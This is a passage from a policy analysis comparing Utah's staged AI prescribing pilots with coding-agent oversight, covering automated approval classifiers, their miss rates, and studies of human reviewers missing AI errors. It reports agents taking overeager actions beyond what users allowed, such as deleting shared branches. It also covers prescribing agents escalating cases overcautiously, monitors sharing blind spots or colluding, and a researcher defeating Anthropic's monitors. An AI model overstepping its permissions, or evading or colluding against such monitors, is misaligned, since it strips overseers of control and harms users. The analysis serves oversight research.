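Part 3C lists measures but no passing scores. Read literally, it would let an agent that agreed with physicians 80% of the time advance after 250 patients, just as it would an agent with 99% agreement. But the Utah Department of Commerce told the board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, and the policy office says the move needs its approval. Officials therefore mostly decide whether Doctronic advances, using the figures to inform their judgment. They can notice problems that an agreement rate would not show, but the company, the board and the public have little way to predict or dispute the decision.

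Either the policy office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The office can also impose extra safeguards, and its director can amend the company's protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement lapses and the division can again enforce the ordinary rules. The medical board receives the benchmark results and advises the state, but it cannot stop the pilot.

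The agreement has no specific rule for returning to an earlier phase. Officials could use their general powers to restore full review, but they would first have to decide that the evidence justified it.

### Keeping some human contact for riskier drugs

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring patients to share their existing health records or accept a free telehealth appointment. It decided against this because too many patients might lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two and record the reason when someone refused both.

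One of the office's reasons was that physicians were already reviewing every renewal in phase one. That reason no longer applies once phase two begins. Another reason was that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed requiring blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, or any of several blood thinners.

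The proposals for these drugs would still be better than reducing review once for everyone. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the agent would ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and would escalate the case if the patient reported any. The first supply would last 30 days. The patient would see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would then review the case twice a year. For long-term prednisone, a steroid, the patient would see a physician at day 60 and every three months afterwards.

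These appointments would continue however well the agent performed. They would also give the physician a chance to learn something the patient did not type, which the board wanted and the reviewer in phase one lacks. A state could let the agent handle routine renewals alone while requiring regular contact with a doctor for particular drugs. That arrangement is closer to the board's position than the three-phase plan suggests.

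### The first five months

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic had rated the medical risk as no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where its agent and the physicians disagreed. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible vulnerabilities, but the state concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. Physicians were approving every prescription at the time, so the absence of serious incidents reflects their work as well as the agent's.

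The agreement rates discussed earlier, 91% for the first physician alone and 97% for either of two, come from the five-month results published in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first physician had asked for more information in the other 9% of cases, such as a confirmatory laboratory result. In most of those cases, the second physician thought the request unnecessary.

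Physicians also reviewed the agent's escalations and judged 69% appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Of the 28 escalations in the 100 requests above, about nine were overcautious. If the agent handled those nine itself, physicians in phase three would see roughly a quarter of all requests instead of a third. Patients would wait less, but the physicians would have checked a slightly different version of the agent.

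These results also illustrate why a gate needs an exact definition. A later Utah pilot requires 95% agreement. Doctronic would fail that test if only the first physician's answers counted, but pass if approval from either physician were enough. Both calculations use the same patients and recommendations, so anyone who chooses between them after seeing the results can decide whether Doctronic passes.

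The state told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the 9% disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors, and requiring agreement far above 91% could hold back an agent that was as good as its reviewers. Such a requirement could also tempt reviewers to settle doubtful cases in the agent's favour.

### Where the pilot stands now

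Doctronic is in phase one, according to the latest published accounts. It was still there after seven months, and the state's later published answers indicate that its office would have to approve the move to phase two. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The state said that any continuation would require a decision, but it is unclear from published accounts whether the state has granted a continuation.

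As far as the public record shows, Doctronic's agent has not yet renewed a prescription in Utah without a physician's prior approval. Supporters can reasonably cite this as evidence that the state has not rushed. It also means the pilot has not yet produced published evidence about phases two and three, the phases that would test the case for reducing review.

### Later pilots and their gates

Utah set numerical thresholds in its later agreements. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician must approve each of the first 250 requests, and the company needs more than 98% agreement to advance, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review each of the next 1,000 cases after the renewal, and the threshold rises to more than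 99%, which allows at most nine. After that, review drops to monthly random sampling. The stricter second threshold makes sense because most renewals after that stage will get no physician review. The agent must also escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Nolla Health's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further than the renewal pilots because its agent makes the first decision to treat. Patients photograph their faces from five angles and answer a medical questionnaire. The agent scores the acne's severity and chooses among eight medicines applied to the skin. It must block or escalate cases involving severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding or anyone under 18.

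For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the agent sends the prescription and a physician reviews it in a weekly batch. After 500 patients, physicians check at least 10% each month, and every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement and must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires immediate escalation, Holland & Knight reported. It also needs the policy office's approval.

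| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | Starting and renewing acne treatments |
| Approval before action | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, two physicians |
| Review after the fact | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Sampled review | 5 to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
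| Agreement needed | No published threshold | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Nolla's separate rule for hard stops is an improvement. Two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams for the same patient, and an agreement rate can allow for that. Missing a pregnancy, however, is a mistake, and a 95% average could easily hide it. Using two physicians also shows how often they disagree, which makes the agent's agreement rate easier to interpret.

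The state requires 100 supervised cases for starting acne treatment and 250 for renewing an existing prescription, even though starting treatment also involves a diagnosis. The state says it considers how much harm a wrong answer could do and how hard that harm would be to undo. The most likely side effects of Nolla's creams are redness, dryness and peeling. A later section considers whether 100 or 250 cases can justify less review.

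Nolla also has a procedure for restoring full review. The company must report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure to the state within 24 hours, then stop autonomous prescribing and return to physician review of every case. Neither the company nor the state has to agree first that the event shows a wider problem. This requirement to restore review most clearly separates a reversible trial from a gradual removal of supervision.

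The company seems confident that it will not need to go back. It says its agent agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and the pilot was "just a chance to do it live", according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The 95% gate is slightly below the agreement rate the company reports from its internal tests. Passing it would mainly show that the earlier results hold up with real patients, who may upload poor photographs or misunderstand a question.

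Utah approved two more pilots at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions for adults in stable condition. KPCW reported that the state has tried to correct some weaknesses of the Doctronic pilot by requiring better links to patients' health records and using a new formula to judge which drugs are too risky. Expect Fitness uses AI to turn a patient's questionnaire into diagnosis codes and then a plan of pelvic-floor exercises to do at home. Physical therapists review the plans in the first phase. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

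### Outside evaluators

For the early agreement figures, the state relied on Doctronic, which has a financial interest in the result. The state has since begun an independent review and plans to have a third party validate the data Doctronic reports. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that the state announced outside evaluators alongside the October pilots. Evaluators approved by the policy office will now examine new proposals for clinical and technical problems before the state authorises them.

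After launch, auditing firms and academic health organisations will review decision logs with patients' identities removed, and test whether they can get past an agent's safeguards. This should make it harder for a company to select favourable cases to report or define agreement loosely. If a patient left something out, August AI's links to health records may help more than rereading the conversation.

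The evaluators would be most useful if they also had a say in whether a pilot advances. At present the state makes that decision and chooses the evaluators, while also promoting the programme and hoping that other states will recognise its results. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that it has no financial interest in any company and no motive except finding the best policy. Even so, publishing the evaluators' findings before each decision to reduce review would let outsiders check whether the evidence supported it.

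### Beyond prescriptions

The argument also applies outside medicine. Utah's programme is open to AI in any field the state regulates, although most of its work so far has been clinical. California follows a similar sequence with self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public.

Staged autonomy is in one respect easier to justify for cars than for prescriptions, because companies usually learn of serious mistakes sooner. When a test car makes one, the safety driver usually has to take the wheel or the car hits something. A patient who should have stopped taking a drug may feel well for months, and may then see a different doctor who never tells the company. The same number of apparently successful cases is therefore weaker evidence for a prescribing agent than for a car. Organisations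 that want to follow Utah's example should ask how soon they would learn of a mistake before they decide how many good results are enough to reduce review.

Developers already expect to extend their agents' work if the early stages go well. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that once Doctronic's system is "proven safe and effective", the company hopes to add drugs it had left out for safety, including some for diabetes. Fadul would like Nolla's service to accept patients from age 13 if the data support it, and Nolla wants its system to eventually handle a much wider range of medical decisions.

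Michelle Mello has warned that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at the start, TechTarget reported. A staged programme can guard against this by treating each new group of drugs or patients as a new task that begins with full review. Utah has taken a step towards this by requiring each of Doctronic's drug groups to pass separately. By the same reasoning, if Nolla later adds teenagers or pills, those cases would start with review by two physicians, however good its record with adults and creams.

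## The case for replacing case-by-case approval with automated checks

Utah's plan relies on physicians examining each renewal in the first phase. AI companies have seen programmers approve agents' actions many times a day, and they doubt that people keep examining each one. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user gets a prompt before the agent runs a command or changes a file. That can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, mostly about harmless steps such as running a test. The companies argue that people stop reading the prompts, so approval delays the work and catches little. They would rather have a second AI model check the risky actions and have people review the few it flags.

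In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) add that frequent prompts create risks of their own. Some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turn off its restrictions, and others write standing permissions that cover far more than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) likewise reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Without automated checks, many users would therefore probably run agents with no checks.

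Both companies earn more when customers let agents do more. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode, its automated approval system, produce about 25% more code changes. Most of the evidence for the argument comes from the companies' own data, so it matters exactly what they measured.

### What the approval rates measure

Anthropic has published two figures for the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users accept. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports 93%, and the company's August announcement reports 97%. Anthropic does not state the period or the mix of users behind either figure, so the difference does not show that users became more careless.

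A 97% approval rate could reflect either good work by the agent or inattention by the reviewer, as could the physicians' agreement rate in Utah. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently do push back when the question seems worth thinking about. Plans leave more room for disagreement than single commands, so users would reject more of them even if they read both with equal care. Still, the gap is a good reason to ask people about fewer, larger decisions.

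Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose.

### Whether experienced users still supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

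Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but differently. They let the agent work, watch what it does, and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions does suggest that these users have not simply stopped supervising.

Interruptions are much weaker evidence that users would catch a dangerous action. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Most of these interruptions were steering, which people do whether or not the agent is about to cause harm.

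The comparison would also tend to show a rise in interruptions even if supervision had weakened. Someone who approves every action can refuse at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. Without the prompts, users have to interrupt in order to object, so interruptions can rise even if users object less often. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings encourage new users to approve each action. The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February was averaging about five a day.

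The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favorably, concluding that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at a 9% interruption rate, about nine turns in ten run uninterrupted.

Two other results in Anthropic's study suggest that supervision sometimes shrinks. Interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. An agent that succeeds more often may well need less help. But in that case people are supervising less because the agent has improved, and Anthropic would have to defend that with the agent's record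 rather than by saying that supervision had only changed form.

The agent's own questions can partly make up for less case-by-case approval. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic therefore recommends that regulators ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. It argues that such a requirement would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic also says the pattern may not carry over to other fields, because programmers can run code and see whether it works, whereas in medicine, law or finance, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

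### How the automated checks decide

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went too far. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

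In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes later. A command to delete shared branches goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Withholding these prevents the agent from arguing the classifier into a bad decision and keeps hostile instructions on web pages from reaching the classifier. But it also means the classifier sometimes cannot distinguish a detail the agent looked up, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel, from one it made up.

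The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case in a second pass. It compares the command with more than twenty rules on matters such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the organisation and weakening security settings. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised this particular action. "Clean up old branches" is too vague to authorise a mass deletion from a shared server, so the classifier should block the command.

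After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. By August, Anthropic had added sending code or secrets to an external destination as a category the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A separate check scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

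According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex, that product instead reviews only actions that would go outside a sandbox. Inside this restricted area, the agent can by default read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without review, but it cannot use the network. When the agent asks to go outside the sandbox, for example to edit a file elsewhere, a second Codex agent judges the request.

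This reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, the agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer may refuse again if the organisation's policy forbids the action.

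Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. The agent carries out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. After four of those refusals the agent finds a safer way, and after the other three it stops to ask the user. In manual mode, the user would have had to decide on all 720.

When Anthropic also gave its classifier the agent's explanations and tool outputs, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing.

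Both systems work best when the action itself looks dangerous, such as deleting a shared branch. They would help less with the lisinopril patient whose high potassium isn't mentioned, because a second model reading the same answers would probably approve the renewal too.

### How often the checks fail

The companies have published several miss rates. A miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a checking model let through. An action is "overeager" when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user allowed.

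| Checking model | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Codex auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex auto-review | Artificial attacks using hidden instructions | 0.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from an agent's real attempts to solve users' problems. The classifier missed nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

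Anthropic could have missed fewer overeager actions by using only the classifier's quick first check, which missed 6.6% of them but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That may be a sensible tradeoff for a programmer whose work is easy to restore, but an organisation whose agent moves money might prefer more false alarms and fewer misses.

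If 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would let 17 of them through and block about 400 harmless actions, at Anthropic's published rates. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as the paid testers did, would let 86 through. Someone who read every prompt carefully might do better than both, and Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a person. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

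Anthropic's later tests are encouraging but harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and it then missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, so auto mode had very few attacks left to stop. Against an OpenAI model running with auto-review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, though OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

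Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions.

OpenAI's best-known figure, that auto-review approves about 99% of requests, measures how convenient auto-review is. The company took requests that its own staff had approved and checked how often auto-review agreed. If some of those approvals were careless, auto-review scored well by repeating them. OpenAI says that testers misled auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer at OpenAI, said that GPT-5.6 most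 commonly deleted files by accident when users had given it full access without auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is consistent with the checks helping, but Sottiaux did not say how many people work in each mode.

### How much of the companies' own work people read

AI companies also rely on automated checks for the agents that help them build new AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects the companies' disclosures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised it, corrected it and approved the result.

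Much of the checking happens after the agent has acted, when AI monitors go through transcripts of what it did. On the platform Anthropic's staff use most, these monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions reached further review. In the last phase of Utah's plan, physicians would still read at least one renewal in twenty.

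Reading 50 transcripts a week, though a small share, might be enough if the monitors flagged every serious problem and the filters passed on the worst. But people who read only flagged transcripts can't tell whether the monitors catch every serious problem, because they see the false alarms and not the misses. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant known flaws and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

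They also worry about delay. Anthropic says people almost always review a transcript within a week of the agent's work, which is fine for improving the monitors but slow for stopping harm. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, enough time for an agent to do a great deal.

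People still set the broad direction of research, and chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make the most consequential yes-or-no decisions. Pistillo and colleagues say these decisions include whether to begin a costly training run, release a model or loosen the oversight of agents. They doubt that this division of work will last. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little beyond the overall direction. Claude's sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so each remaining human step seems to hold up more work as the agents get faster. Anthropic said in a November filing that it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but it has not said which.

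### Whether the checking model shares the agent's blind spots

A second check catches more errors if it is independent of the first, but two copies of the same model are hardly independent. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they oversee, or even collude with them. If an agent mistakes a database for a disposable test copy, a closely related model may make the same mistake. At OpenAI, a model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that the reviewer and the code-writing agent are part of the same Codex model. Developers reacted positively to more than 80% of its reviews, but that figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviews missed.

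The companies reply that a model behaves differently when it has a different job. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI trains the working agent to finish tasks, which inclines it to treat restrictions as obstacles, while the reviewer only has to judge whether an action should go ahead. Anthropic's classifier never reads the agent's account of why an action is safe, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot affect its decision. These measures address the pressure to finish a task and the risk of the agent persuading its reviewer, but they do less about a gap in knowledge that both models have from training.

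A person might fill that gap, but not by clicking through prompts. In Anthropic's study, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them. Someone with time to investigate might have stopped more, which supports the companies' proposal to concentrate human attention. To catch such commands, reviewers have to examine some of the work the monitors passed as well as what they flagged.

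Deliberate deception is a harder problem than honest error. OpenAI says auto-review does not defend against a model that strategically hides its intentions, and that companies need other kinds of monitoring for that. Anthropic said in March that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, and that it had tuned its classifier mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The published miss rates are therefore weak evidence of how often these checks would miss an agent that is trying to avoid detection.

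METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested Anthropic's monitors with that possibility in mind. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless thought this would be very hard for the models of the time. The researcher could plan in private, and monitors that had also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

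In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, a good safety record with today's agents is weak evidence that the same monitors will be adequate for more capable ones.

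## Do reviewers catch the agent's errors?

AI companies that want to drop case-by-case approval argue that people who approve an agent's actions miss most of the bad ones. The Utah licensing board expects a clinician to catch them. Researchers can test both claims by planting errors in an AI system's work and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch. This count alone can't show whether review is worthwhile, because reviewers also reject some good recommendations. If those rejections do more harm than the caught errors would have done, the agent would have done better without review.

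### Thirty-six programmers and an agent with hidden bugs

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python each built six small pieces of software with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. Each piece had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

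The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, a bug that broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The order varied between participants. They saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the last three.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. They left the other 43 in the code they handed over, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the bug, so it would have given a manager almost no help in identifying the broken code.

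Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, which involved adding up a member's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the bug, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence of the bug. In five of these they didn't recognize what the evidence meant, and in another four they understood it but failed to fix the code.

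Participants spent almost eleven minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and under six on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that the others would have succeeded by looking longer. Skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. These results favour choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, as Utah does with licensed physicians, rather than for their familiarity with the tool.

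Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often participants fixed silent defects after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If one success is enough to make people relax, it will be hard to stay alert during validation, because a good agent produces long runs of successes. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 40%. Overall, participants caught 39% of silent defects before seeing a visible failure and 40% after, so any benefit from seeing the failure was brief at best. The researchers call the result suggestive.

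The 39% depends heavily on which bugs the researchers planted. Participants fixed one of them 75% of the time and another only 8%. They also had more reason to be suspicious than someone reviewing a good agent's real work. Four tasks in six contained a defect, and after seeing their first results some participants suspected a trap and checked harder. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. On the other hand, one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and people might check more carefully when their employer depends on the code. Anthropic's paid testers, who also weren't working on their own projects, did far worse.

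### Shortcuts in everyday work

Research on how people oversee agents in their jobs has barely begun. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents every day, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Hardly any watched the agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards and had found ways to do so without reading all of it.

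Many reviewers had agreed on a plan with the agent beforehand and then judged its work by that plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Passing tests would not have revealed any of the silent defects in the Singapore and MIT team's experiment, which were designed to pass the checks. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, or the names of the functions it had written, and looked further only if something seemed odd.

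Some developers trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log would show a thorough review, even though the developer may not have known Go well enough to catch errors. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't share the same gap in knowledge.

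Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of review, not laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, people find it harder to understand code they didn't write, and after each fix the developer has to check that the agent hasn't changed something else. Several developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other systems relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that nobody would use. We can't tell from the interviews how many bugs got through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Most of the 17 also gave their agents small tasks, and developers who now hand over a day's work at a time probably find full review even harder.

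Mitchell and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that study, add that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user. A programmer in a hurry to finish a feature has to decide whether the agent's next step is safe, and every refusal delays the work. The physicians who review renewals in Utah don't have quite this conflict, because they aren't waiting for the tablets, but they do work for the company that wants the agent to succeed.

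### Physicians who received wrong advice

Several trials have now addressed whether trained clinicians resist bad advice better than programmers notice bad code. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

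The physicians offered sound AI advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group chose to use it.

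These averages understate what happened when the advice was wrong, because they include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the other three cases account for the whole loss, physicians lost about 28 points on them. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) suggests that flawed advice can be worse than none. In its simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below what the participants achieved unaided. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice, but gave that advice to both groups to test a remedy.

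Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. About 80% of ratings were correct at every level of experience when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the figure dropped to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 46% for very experienced ones. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, and one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be unlikely to reach a clinic. The study therefore measures how far radiologists defer to a machine they have learned to trust, not how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

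Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help reviewers catch the AI's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found something similar with citations. In their study, 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Everyone saw the AI's answer second, so this was not a randomised trial, but it recorded each physician's answers before and after.

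With the AI's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the difference is very large, and it suggests that an agent's wrong answer can be harder for reviewers to reject when its evidence is neatly presented.

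The published counts also give an estimate of how many of the AI's errors review would have caught. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92 (34%). In 44 of the 92, the physicians had been wrong before they saw the AI's answer, so their problem was a lack of knowledge rather than deference to the AI.

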